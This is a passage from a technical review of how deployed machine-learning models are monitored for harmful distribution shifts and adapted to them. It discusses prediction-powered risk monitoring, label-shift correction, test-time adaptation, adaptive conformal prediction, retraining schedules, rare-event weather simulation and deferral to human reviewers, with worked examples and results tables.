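All these tests can detect harmless changes. To detect harm itself, a monitor needs at least some correct answers. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combined a small number of them with predicted labels from a second model. In its simplest form, their estimate of the error at each step is

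$$\hat R=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(\tilde x_j),\tilde y_j\big)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)-\ell\big(f(x_i),\hat y_i\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average error on N unlabelled cases, computed as if the second model's predicted labels ỹ were correct. The second term corrects for that model's mistakes. It is the error measured with true labels y minus the error measured with predicted labels ŷ, on the same n labelled cases. For example, suppose the predicted labels imply an error rate of 10% on the unlabelled cases and 9% on the labelled cases, where the true rate is 14%. The estimate is then 10% + (14% − 9%) = 15%.

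The correction makes the estimate right on average no matter how poor the second model is, and a good second model makes the estimate less noisy. The full method multiplies both terms that use predicted labels by an adjustable weight, so it can rely less on a poor model.

The monitor then calculates a lower limit on the average error since monitoring began, and raises an alarm when this limit exceeds the original error plus a stated tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the designer chooses. In most of the experiments that level was 25%, which is high for a system that triggers expensive retraining. A lower level would have lengthened the delays.

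Each step in the experiments provided one case with a true label and 15 without. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with one that used only the true labels.

| Test | Error passes the tolerance | Alarm with true and predicted labels | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with gradually increasing noise | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Language model given harder questions from step 200 | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

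The predicted labels shortened the delay by about 20% in the image test and 12% in the language-model test. A method that used no true labels never raised an alarm in the image test. More accurate second models shortened the delay further. In the language-model test, the alarm came on average at step 509 with the weakest of the five models tested and at step 450 with the strongest.

Part of the remaining delay comes from averaging errors over the whole period. If the error rate jumps by 20 percentage points and the tolerance is 5, the running average passes the tolerance only once the bad period is a third as long as the good period before it. That takes 67 steps after a good period of 200 steps and 1,000 after one of 3,000. Zhang and colleagues chose this average because they wanted to detect lasting harm rather than brief lapses. The method also requires a true label at every step. A hospital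 could arrange this by having a doctor check one scan in 16, but a lender cannot find out today whether a new loan will default.

### Harmful and harmless shifts in tabular data

When no true labels are available, a monitor can look for changes that tend to accompany errors. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with *prior-fitted networks*, which make predictions from tables of data. Developers train such a network once on millions of artificial datasets. It can then take a new table of labelled and unlabelled cases and predict the missing labels without further training.

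The detector CALD briefly retrains the last layers of the network to make it change its predictions on the new batch while still answering a set of familiar labelled cases correctly. If the new batch resembles the familiar cases, these aims conflict, and the error on the familiar cases stays high. If the batch is unfamiliar, the network can change its predictions there with less effect on the familiar cases. CALD therefore raises an alarm when the error on the familiar cases ends up unusually low.

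The researchers tested CALD on 14 datasets, using batches of 128 cases. They called a shift harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, and seven of the shifts did. The table gives separate averages over the seven harmful shifts and the seven others for CALD and four of the 15 existing detectors, all set to a 5% false-alarm rate on data with no shift.

| Detector | What it monitors | Alarms on harmful shifts | Silence on harmless shifts |
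|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | The network's internal features | 94% | 17% |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance from familiar cases | 86% | 14% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Distance from familiar classes | 65% | 61% |
| Highest predicted probability | The network's confidence | 95% | 45% |
| CALD with the TabICL network | Conflict during retraining | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with the TabPFN network | Conflict during retraining | 77% | 47% |

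MMD detected the harmful shifts very well, but it also raised alarms on most of the harmless ones. For example, one network was trained on labelled census records of men and then had to predict the incomes of women. The inputs were clearly different, but accuracy rose from 82% to 91%. Most of the existing detectors, including MMD, still raised an alarm every time, while CALD never did.

CALD had the study's best overall balance between detecting harmful shifts and ignoring harmless ones, but its advantage is modest. Simply monitoring the network's confidence detected harmful shifts about as often as the better version of CALD. CALD raised fewer false alarms on harmless shifts, but that difference came mostly from the census dataset. The researchers also chose one of CALD's settings for each dataset using data they knew had shifted, which would not be available before a real shift, though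 they report that a fixed setting gave similar average results.

The line between harmful and harmless shifts is also debatable. On a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 90.8%, which was just small enough a drop to count as harmless. But the error rate nearly doubled, and some users, such as a bank, might want an alarm for that.

Nguyen and colleagues show that no monitor without labels can perfectly separate shifts that reduce a model's accuracy from shifts that don't. Accuracy depends on how many cases fall where the model makes mistakes. A shift among cases the model gets right can change the inputs a great deal without affecting accuracy, and a monitor without labels cannot identify those cases.

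### Detection compared with a drift-resilient model

A model can also be trained to account for shifts instead of detecting them. In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) trained a prior-fitted network on artificial datasets in which the causal relations between variables change over time. Given dated cases, the network can estimate how the relations are changing and extend the trend. On 18 datasets with shifts over time, eight of them artificial, its accuracy on later data was 74.4%, compared with 68.8% for the strongest alternative.

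When Nguyen and colleagues tried this network on their own 14 datasets, it lowered accuracy on the shifted data by 1.4 points on average, and by 2.2 points on the harmful shifts. Every harmful shift remained harmful. The two studies' results are compatible because Helli and colleagues tested changes that unfold over a series of periods, while most of Nguyen and colleagues' shifts are jumps from one group to another, such as from one hospital to the next or from photographs to sketches. These jumps contain no trend for the network to extend. The drift-resilient network may still help when conditions change steadily, but its users need a way to notice other kinds of change. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a detector should run before the network.

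### Changed customers or broken data

An input monitor can also raise an alarm because the data are wrong. Leest and colleagues describe a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave, partly from how much they listen. If listeners lose interest, their recorded activity falls and more of them leave. If a fault stops the system from matching some users to their listening records, their recorded activity falls to zero, but they are no more likely to leave. The inputs can look the same in both cases, but a loss of interest may require a new model, while the fault requires a repair to the database.

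The cause of the shift also determines how to estimate the model's current accuracy without new labels. One method reweights old labelled cases to match the new inputs, which assumes that the customers have changed. Another, optimal transport, moves the old labels onto the new inputs, which assumes that only the way data is recorded has changed. Leest and colleagues measured how far each estimate was from the model's true F1 score, which rates accuracy from 0 to 1.

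| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The recording of their activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption was right, but when the assumption was wrong, the method did worse than assuming no change. Neither method helped when both things had changed.

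Their own method uses records that many data systems already keep, such as whether each attempt to match a user succeeded. It reproduces the fault on old labelled data, for example by blanking out the same share of entries. It then reweights those cases to match the current customers, using only inputs that the fault did not affect, and measures the model's accuracy on the result. In tests on the music service with missing data, the average error in the estimated F1 score was 0.068, compared with 0.099 for reweighting alone and 0.112 for assuming no change. On one set of loan data with missing entries, however, assuming no change gave the best F1 estimate.

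The method can also show which fault is worth repairing. In a 12-week simulation with five faults, a failed match affected many users in week 6, but repairing it would have improved accuracy only a little. Correcting how the system recorded payment types would have improved accuracy the most. Engineers who relied on an alarm based on the size of each fault would have worked on the wrong fault.

In the same simulation, the correct answers arrived after 37 days. The estimates missed a sharp fall in accuracy in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving was almost double that of the week before. Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause, but their method assumes that the relation between inputs and answers stays the same, so a change in that relation would explain the failure. The main experiments also used simulated faults that the researchers had already identified. Finding the fault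 is a separate problem, and the estimates got worse when some faults went unidentified.

### Detectors of invented text and the minimum delay

Itkin tested detectors of invented text on 2,700 answers from language models, 943 of which contained invented text. The detectors were much slower than the theoretical minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens. Itkin also measured how many changes each detector caught at one false alarm per 100 tokens.

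| Detector | Average delay when it caught the change | Share of changes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Simple linear score for each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| More flexible score for each token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The recurrent network, which takes earlier tokens into account, was the fastest but missed three-quarters of the changes. Most of its advantage over the linear detector came from a better score for each token, and only about 4.5 tokens of that advantage came from adding up evidence over time.

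Even the successful alarms may come too late, because invented passages lasted about 11 tokens on average and a typical one would be over by the time the alarm sounded. False alarms would also be frequent. An answer in this collection has about 120 tokens, so at one false alarm per 100 tokens, a completely accurate answer would get about one on average. Limiting false alarms to 1% of accurate answers would require a rate of about one per 10,000 tokens, and the detectors would then catch even fewer invented passages.

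Itkin tried to close the gap by generating each answer five more times and checking for contradictions. This added information to the measurements but did not make the detector faster.

### How to judge a monitor

Studies need to measure false alarms, delay and missed harm together, at the same threshold, because any one of them is easy to improve at the expense of the others. For example, a monitor that always raises an alarm has no delay but many false alarms. Many studies leave out one of the three. Nguyen and colleagues measured missed harm and false alarms for fixed batches but not the delay in a continuous stream, while Almansour and Tonguz left out the time needed to collect images.

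The share of alarms caused by harmful shifts also depends on how common harmless shifts are. If harmless shifts were four times as common as harmful ones, then with the detection rates in Nguyen and colleagues' study, about 36% of the shifts that trigger the better version of CALD would be harmful, compared with 30% for the confidence monitor and 22% for MMD. Engineers who find nothing wrong after most alarms may start to ignore them.

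The right balance between false alarms and late detection depends on what each costs. In an invented example, a lender has one harmful shift a year and pays $1,000 to investigate each false alarm. An input monitor raises 20 false alarms a year and detects 95% of harmful shifts within two days, and the lender discovers the rest after 180 days. An error monitor raises one false alarm a year and detects every harmful shift, but takes 40 days. The better choice depends on how much the lender loses each day that a harmful shift goes undetected.

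| Situation | Yearly cost with the input monitor | Yearly cost with the error monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful shift costs $1,000 a day | $30,900 | $41,000 |
| A harmful shift costs $250 a day | $22,700 | $11,000 |
| A harmful shift costs $1,000 a day, and half of them do not affect the inputs | $115,000 | $41,000 |

The input monitor is better when shifts cause serious harm and visibly change the inputs. When half of the harmful shifts leave the inputs unchanged, the harm from missed shifts outweighs everything else.

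An organisation can also use both methods, and get correct answers sooner when the inputs trigger an alarm. If a hospital's input monitor raises an alarm, a radiologist could check 50 recent X-rays the same day. A model that is normally wrong 5% of the time would make two or three mistakes in 50, while one whose error rate had risen to 20% would make about ten.

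## Tests of methods that adapt to a shift

A hospital can find out that its model has gone wrong by checking 50 X-rays, but the model's predictions won't improve until someone fixes the problem. The available methods for doing this differ mainly in how much information they require about the new conditions, and those that require the least rely on the strongest assumptions about what has changed.

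| Method | New information it uses | Shift it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Label-shift correction | How often the model gives each answer | Label shift |
| Test-time adaptation | New inputs without labels | Covariate shift |
| Adaptive conformal prediction | The correct answer to each case, soon after the prediction | Any, but it corrects only the stated uncertainty |
| Retraining | Many labelled cases from after the change | Any that lasts long enough |

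### Correcting for label shift

Suppose a pneumonia detector catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of other patients. In a normal month 5% of patients have pneumonia and the detector flags about 9% of X-rays. Now it flags 22%. If q is the share of patients who have pneumonia now, then

$$0.22=0.90\,q+0.05\,(1-q),\qquad q=\frac{0.22-0.05}{0.90-0.05}=0.20$$

The hospital gets this figure without labelling any new X-rays. A flagged patient is also more likely to have pneumonia when the disease is more common. About 49% of flagged patients had it when 5% of all patients did, compared with about 82% at 20%.

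The calculation goes back to epidemiology in the 1960s. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, proved that it works for any number of possible answers, given enough data and three conditions. The inputs typical of each answer must stay the same, which is the definition of label shift. Every answer that occurs now must also have occurred in the training data. The model's outputs must differ enough from one answer to another for the equations to have a single solution. They note that the task is impossible without some assumption about what has stayed the same.

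Concept drift breaks the first condition. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of cloudy patches in chest X-rays, which might have been labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. Suppose the detector looks for bacterial pneumonia, which still affects 5% of patients, but COVID-19 patients raise the detector's false-positive rate from 5% to 18.4%. It again flags 22% of X-rays, and the formula again gives 20%, four times the true rate. The hospital would tell its doctors that 82% of flagged patients have bacterial pneumonia when only about 20% do. The old figure of 49% would have been closer to the truth.

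Sometimes the formula gives an impossible result, which reveals the problem. If the detector flagged only 3% of patients, the estimated disease rate would be negative, so something other than the disease rate must have changed (or the sample was too small). But 20% looks plausible, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) tested existing methods for estimating how common a class is in new data, using several simulated types of shift. Many methods that handled label shift failed on other types, and none handled all of them. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that a popular alternative, which uses the model's predicted probabilities, requires the model to still be reasonably accurate on the new data, a condition that later papers rarely mention.

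A hospital can check part of the assumption. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes a procedure that estimates the new disease rate, adjusts the comparison for it, and tests whether the old and new images still differ. If they don't, label shift explains the change. Any remaining difference means the images themselves have changed, which makes the simple correction unsafe. The procedure sorts shifts into label shift, covariate shift and a mixture of the two, but has no category for concept drift.

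### Adapting a network to unlabelled inputs

*Test-time adaptation* adjusts a network while it is in use, on the unlabelled inputs it receives. Many image networks rescale their internal signals with averages recorded during training, and these averages are wrong for, say, noisy pictures. The simplest method replaces them with averages from the current batch of images. A method called TENT also changes a small set of parameters to make the network's predictions more confident. It does so by reducing their entropy,

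$$H=-\sum_{c}p_c\ln p_c$$

where p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c. A prediction split 60/40 between two classes has an entropy of 0.67, and one split 90/10 has an entropy of 0.33.

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested both methods on small photographs with 15 types of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity.

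| Severity of damage | Accuracy without adaptation | New averages only | TENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| 5 (worst) | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

These are large gains for a method that uses no labels. Most of the benefit came from the new averages, which alone added 12.2 points across all 75 combinations of damage and severity, while TENT added 13.3. Each method also made the network less accurate on six or seven of those combinations, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast, where the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate.

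The risk grows with time because TENT makes predictions more confident whether they are right or wrong, and each update builds on the last. Eventually the network may give the same few answers to every input, which researchers call *model collapse*. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no sign of it, but their stream was short, at 256 batches. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, used much longer streams of photographs from 1,000 classes, in which one kind of image damage gradually replaced another. They tested ETA, a method related to TENT that learns only from selected images.

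| Method | Easy stream | Medium stream | Hard stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ETA | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| ETA, reset at fixed intervals | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA, reset when predictions bunch together | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |

On the hard stream, ETA did worse than leaving the network unchanged. Resetting all the parameters to their original values at fixed intervals prevented this, but accuracy dropped after each reset and took time to recover. Lim and colleagues' method, in the last row, measures how strongly the predictions favour a few classes and resets the network when this measure rises above its running average. It restores only the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong guesses tends to start, and restores more of them when the rise is larger. The best accuracies on the hard stream, achieved with a different base method,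 were still only 22% for this network and 28% for a more recent type of network, which are too low for most uses.

Predictions that fall mostly in one class can be correct, since a camera in a lorry park sees mostly lorries. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) explains that such a lopsided stream lets a network's bias build up, and tests methods on streams in which the same 50 of 1,000 classes dominate throughout. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) distinguishes a lopsided stream from a faulty network by keeping one representative of every class and regularly running the network on all of them. A network that is working properly spreads them over all the classes whatever the camera sees, so if more than a quarter land in one class, the method restores the original weights.

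Adaptation also takes time, which matters in a drone or a car. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) compared nine methods under 16 kinds of time pressure and 15 types of image damage. The method that usually performed best with unlimited time was beaten in 211 of the 240 tests. When images arrive at a fixed rate, a slow method has to skip some of them. If it can process only half, it must be twice as accurate on those as the unadapted network to get as many right overall.

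None of these methods can adapt to concept drift. The articles that reached the reader who bought a house looked the same after the purchase as before, and making the app more confident in its old predictions would only have slowed its adjustment.

### Widening the margins after a miss

When correct answers arrive soon after each prediction, a system can track how large its errors have become. *Conformal prediction* uses past errors to put a margin around each new prediction. To miss 10% of the time, it makes the margin just wide enough to cover 90% of past errors. After a shift this margin is often too narrow, because the recorded errors date from before the shift, when prediction was easier.

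Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed correcting it after every case:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

Here α is the target miss rate, and αₜ is the working rate that sets the margin for case t. The error term is 1 if the true value fell outside the margin (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside (a hit), and γ is the step size. A miss lowers the working rate, which widens the next margin. When the target is 10%, a hit raises the working rate by one-ninth as much as a miss lowers it.

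Suppose a model values houses, and its past errors are spread evenly between zero and $100,000. House prices then suddenly fall, so its valuations are far too high. For simplicity, assume the new errors are not added to the record of past errors. With a target of 10% and a large step of 0.05, a run might go as follows.

| Case | Working miss rate | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | $90,000 | Miss |
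| 2 | 0.055 | $94,500 | Miss |
| 3 | 0.010 | $99,000 | Hit |
| 4 | 0.015 | $98,500 | Miss |
| 5 | −0.030 | Unlimited | Hit |

When the working rate falls below zero, the margin becomes unlimited, so a miss is impossible and the rate climbs again, returning to zero after six hits. With Gibbs and Candès's own step of 0.005, it would take 23 misses in a row from the start to reach an unlimited margin.

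Because the working rate can never stray far below 0 or above 1, the share of misses must approach the target, whatever happens to the data. If the target is 10% and the working rate starts there, the share of misses m over the first T cases satisfies

$$|m-0.1|\;\le\;\frac{0.9+\gamma}{\gamma\,T}$$

This guarantee holds even under concept drift, but it is only informative over the long run. With a step of 0.005, the bound is about 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 after 10,000. A forecaster could also satisfy it with unlimited margins on nine cases out of ten and far too narrow ones on the tenth.

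Wider margins also don't make the valuations more accurate. A bank that sees "$400,000, give or take $99,000" knows not to rely on the figure, which is very useful, but it still doesn't know what the house is worth.

Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on daily swings in share prices. For Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, fixed margins missed far more often than the intended 10%, while adaptive margins stayed close to it. The miss rate was averaged over 500 trading days, so even 20 misses in a row would raise it by only four percentage points, and the test shows little about the first weeks of the crisis. The correct answer for a share price is also known the next day, whereas a lender that waits two years to learn how a loan turned out would be widening its margins in response to loans made two years earlier.

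Prediction margins can also be slow to narrow after a model has adapted to a shift. Jun and Ohn (2025), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, point out that the usual methods never update past errors, so errors from just after a change stay on record even once the model has improved. Their method recalculates every past error with the latest model. In a simulation with one sudden change, it covered the true value 90.5% of the time against a target of 90%. The same regression without the recalculation covered 95.5%, with margins about 43% wider than needed. The method works only for certain kinds of regression, in which a shortcut makes the recalculation practical.

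### When retraining repays its cost

Retraining can repair predictions, even after concept drift, if enough labelled cases have arrived. Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026), in *From Competition to Collaboration*, used a classifier to predict which questions on the Stack Exchange forums would attract many views. Without retraining, its AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 over 52 weeks, so by the end it ranked questions slightly worse than chance.

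They also retrained it every 13 weeks on all the data up to that point. Its AUC then stayed mostly between 0.65 and 0.70, with peaks of about 0.80 in the weeks of retraining. Quarterly retraining helped, but the peaks didn't last, which suggests that these forums change a lot within a quarter. Many of the most-viewed questions were about newly released AI tools.

For retail sales, by contrast, Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, found that less frequent retraining kept forecasts about as accurate and used less computing time. The study compared ten forecasting methods on 28,298 daily sales series from Walmart and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers, with schedules from constant retraining to none. A likely reason for the result is that the models take recent sales as an input, so they can follow a rise in demand without changing their parameters.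 Each model also learns from thousands of products at once, which makes it less sensitive to a change in any one of them.

The right schedule therefore depends on what retraining gains and what it costs. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add up the cost of every retraining and every error over T periods. Let c be the cost of retraining once, e the cost of an error and N the number of predictions per period. Let L be the largest difference in error rate between models trained one period apart, when tested on the same data. Then the best schedule has at most

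$$T-\sqrt{\frac{c}{e\,N\,L}}$$

retrainings. Suppose a firm makes 2,000 predictions a month, retraining costs $50,000, an error costs $100, and a month's newer data changes the error rate by at most 0.2 percentage points. Over 12 months the limit is 0.8, so the firm should not retrain at all. A direct calculation agrees. Retraining in month six could cut the error rate by at most 1.2 points for seven months, which would save $16,800. If each error cost $1,000, the limit would be eight retrainings, and that single one could save up to $168,000.

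Some detectors trigger retraining whenever the data shift. Regol and colleagues found that these work well when retraining is cheap but trigger it far too often when it is expensive. Their alternative method uses the results of past models on later data (in effect, a drift matrix) to forecast how accurate the present model and its possible replacements will be. It beat the existing methods on seven datasets. Firms often have only 10 to 20 past models to learn from, so the forecasts have to be simple.

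### Keeping what the model already knew

Fono and colleagues retrained on their whole record, which preserves old knowledge but lets old questions outnumber new ones. *Continual learning* instead updates a model on new data as they arrive, without retraining on all the earlier data. Its typical failure is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which updates for new conditions overwrite parameters that suited the old ones. This matters only if the old conditions return, as winter does every year.

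One common defence penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most before. Lim and colleagues add to the training objective the term

$$\lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\bar\theta_i)^2$$

where θᵢ is a parameter's current value and θ̄ᵢ is an average of its earlier values. Fᵢ estimates how much the predictions depended on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Unimportant parameters can move freely, while important ones stay close to their earlier values.

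To test whether a network benefits from seeing the same conditions again, the researchers repeated a cycle of four severe types of image damage 20 times. With resets to the original network at fixed intervals, accuracy was 35.6% in the first cycle and 35.8% in the last, so almost no benefit carried over. With their selective resets and the penalty, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 43.0%. The penalty contributed only a little to the gain. In a separate test on the long streams, removing it lowered average accuracy from 38.3% to 37.8%, while replacing the selective resets with full ones lowered it to 35.4%.

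These results concern damaged images, whose correct labels stay the same. After concept drift, some of what the model learned is wrong, and a penalty on forgetting it will slow the correction.

### Adapting to noise or to a change that reverses

Any method that adapts to real shifts can also adapt to apparent shifts caused by chance. Suppose the pneumonia detector sees 50 X-rays a week, and the true rate of pneumonia stays at 5%. The share it flags will typically vary by about four percentage points from week to week by chance, and the estimated rate of pneumonia by about five. A hospital that corrected its probabilities every week could wrongly conclude that there was an outbreak one week and that pneumonia had nearly disappeared the next.

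A weak detector makes this worse. If it flagged 55% of true cases and 45% of other patients, the formula would divide by 0.10 instead of 0.85, which would multiply any error in the flagged share by ten. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that small errors in the measured detection rates can grow in the same way. Adaptive margins have a similar problem. In the house-price example, one miss widened the margin from $98,500 to unlimited.

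Frequent retraining can also make forecasts less stable from one update to the next. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) found that retraining less often did not reduce stability and sometimes improved it. A shop that orders stock months ahead may value stability as much as a small gain in accuracy.

Real changes can also end before the response arrives or soon after. Suppose a disruption lasts eight weeks and a firm needs six weeks to collect labels and release a new model. If it does nothing, its model is wrong for eight weeks. If it responds, the old model is wrong for six weeks and the new one is right for two. Conditions then return to normal, and the new model is wrong for another six weeks while the firm replaces it, which brings the total to 12 weeks of errors. If errors do equal harm in both periods, adapting helps only when the change lasts more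 than twice as long as the response takes. Keeping the old model ready can shorten the second delay to the time it takes someone to notice that conditions are back to normal.

Some false alarms, however, do little harm. Accuracy improved when Lim and colleagues lowered the threshold for a reset, even though the method then sometimes reset a network that was working properly. A partial reset uses few resources and limits the damage from a run of biased updates. Replacing a hospital's model on a false alarm would waste far more, so it makes sense to demand stronger evidence before doing it.

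### Simulating events that have not happened

All these methods come too late to help with the first case of an unprecedented event. For weather, physics-based simulations can supply examples missing from the historical record.

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, make such examples out of real storms. They started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Nova Scotia in September 2022, and searched for a small change to the weather two days earlier that would have led to an outcome like Hurricane Sandy, which turned west into the East Coast of the United States in 2012. They adjusted the starting conditions 1,000 times, each time reducing a penalty for missing the target and for straying too far from the real weather. With the final adjustments, the simulated Fiona merged with a trough of low pressure and struck the mid-Atlantic coast with a central pressure of 919 hPa, well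 below Sandy's 940. Similar searches worked for four other hurricanes.

The model behind this is a hybrid that solves the equations of motion for the large-scale flow and adds learned corrections for what its grid leaves out. The physical part restricts the results to storms that obey those equations, whereas a network trained only on past weather may produce storms that violate them. But the corrections are learned from ERA5 and may be unreliable in a storm unlike any in that record, and the grid is too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane. The simulated tracks are therefore more convincing than the simulated peak winds, the quantity that learned forecasts get wrong.

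The method also can't be used to estimate how likely such a storm is. Hakim and Agrawal ran 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size, and none came close to the one they had constructed. An emergency planner can still ask what the storm would do to New Jersey, but an insurer needs a probability to set a price.

*Rare-event sampling* simulates extra examples of a rare event while still estimating its probability. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (2025), Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues ran 400 summers in a simplified climate model and paused them at set times. At each pause, they used a fast AI forecast to estimate which runs were heading for a severe heatwave, then copied the promising runs and stopped many of the others. If one run becomes four, each copy counts a quarter as much in the final probability, so the extra heatwaves do not inflate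 the estimate.

The method gave accurate frequencies for heatwaves as rare as one in 50,000 years when checked against 50,000 ordinary runs. Without the copying, 400 runs were reliable only up to about one in 50 years. For a one-in-10,000-year heatwave, the method reduced the computing needed more than a hundredfold by most measures, but only about tenfold by one measure for France. When the researchers used the AI model alone to simulate the summers, it got the frequencies wrong even for heatwaves that occur every decade or so. It was good enough to pick out promising runs, but the physics-based model was still needed to simulate the heatwaves.

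All these frequencies describe the simplified climate model, and Lancelin and colleagues do not address how well it matches the real climate. Both studies suggest using simulated extremes to train AI models. The next test would be to add simulated Category 5 cyclones to a training set that has none and see whether the network then forecasts real ones. Lenders have a harder problem, because they have no equations of motion for predicting how borrowers will behave in a new kind of recession.

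### Handing the case to a person or a safe default

A system can also decline to act on a prediction that is too likely to be wrong. Suppose a human review costs $20, a wrong decision costs $1,000, and the reviewer is always right. Then referring a case saves money on average when the model has more than a 2% chance of being wrong. But a shift also makes the model's estimate of that chance unreliable. If the model estimates a 1% risk of error when the real risk is 10%, the system will keep cases that it should refer.

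The trigger should therefore include something other than the model's own confidence, such as an alarm on the inputs or a recent run of misses. Adaptive conformal margins suit this well because they widen as the model gets worse, so a rule that refers every case above a certain margin will refer more of them. For example, a valuation with a margin of $99,000 is too uncertain to base a loan on, which is a good reason to send a surveyor.

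That can leave reviewers with more cases than they can handle. If a system handles 10,000 cases a day and refers 2% of them, a team that can review 300 a day can handle all 200 referrals. If a shift raises the share to 15%, the system refers 1,500 cases, and 1,200 are left unreviewed on the first day. Waymo's remote assistants faced a surge of this kind during the San Francisco blackout. A team sized for the average day will be too small for such a surge, so the designers need to decide beforehand which cases to review first and when the system should stop accepting new ones.

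Falling back on another model also has limits. Sreeram and colleagues criticise an earlier test of adaptation in which an unadapted model answered whenever the adapting one fell behind. The test assumed that a device could run both models with no extra computational overhead, which is often unrealistic on small hardware. A simpler fallback model may be enough. For Google Flu Trends, a projection from two-week-old figures would have been sufficient.

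Some cases will still not reach a person in time, so the system needs a default action for them. A lender can hold an application for a few days with little harm, but a car can't stop just anywhere, because a stationary car in a junction or in front of a fire engine is also a hazard.
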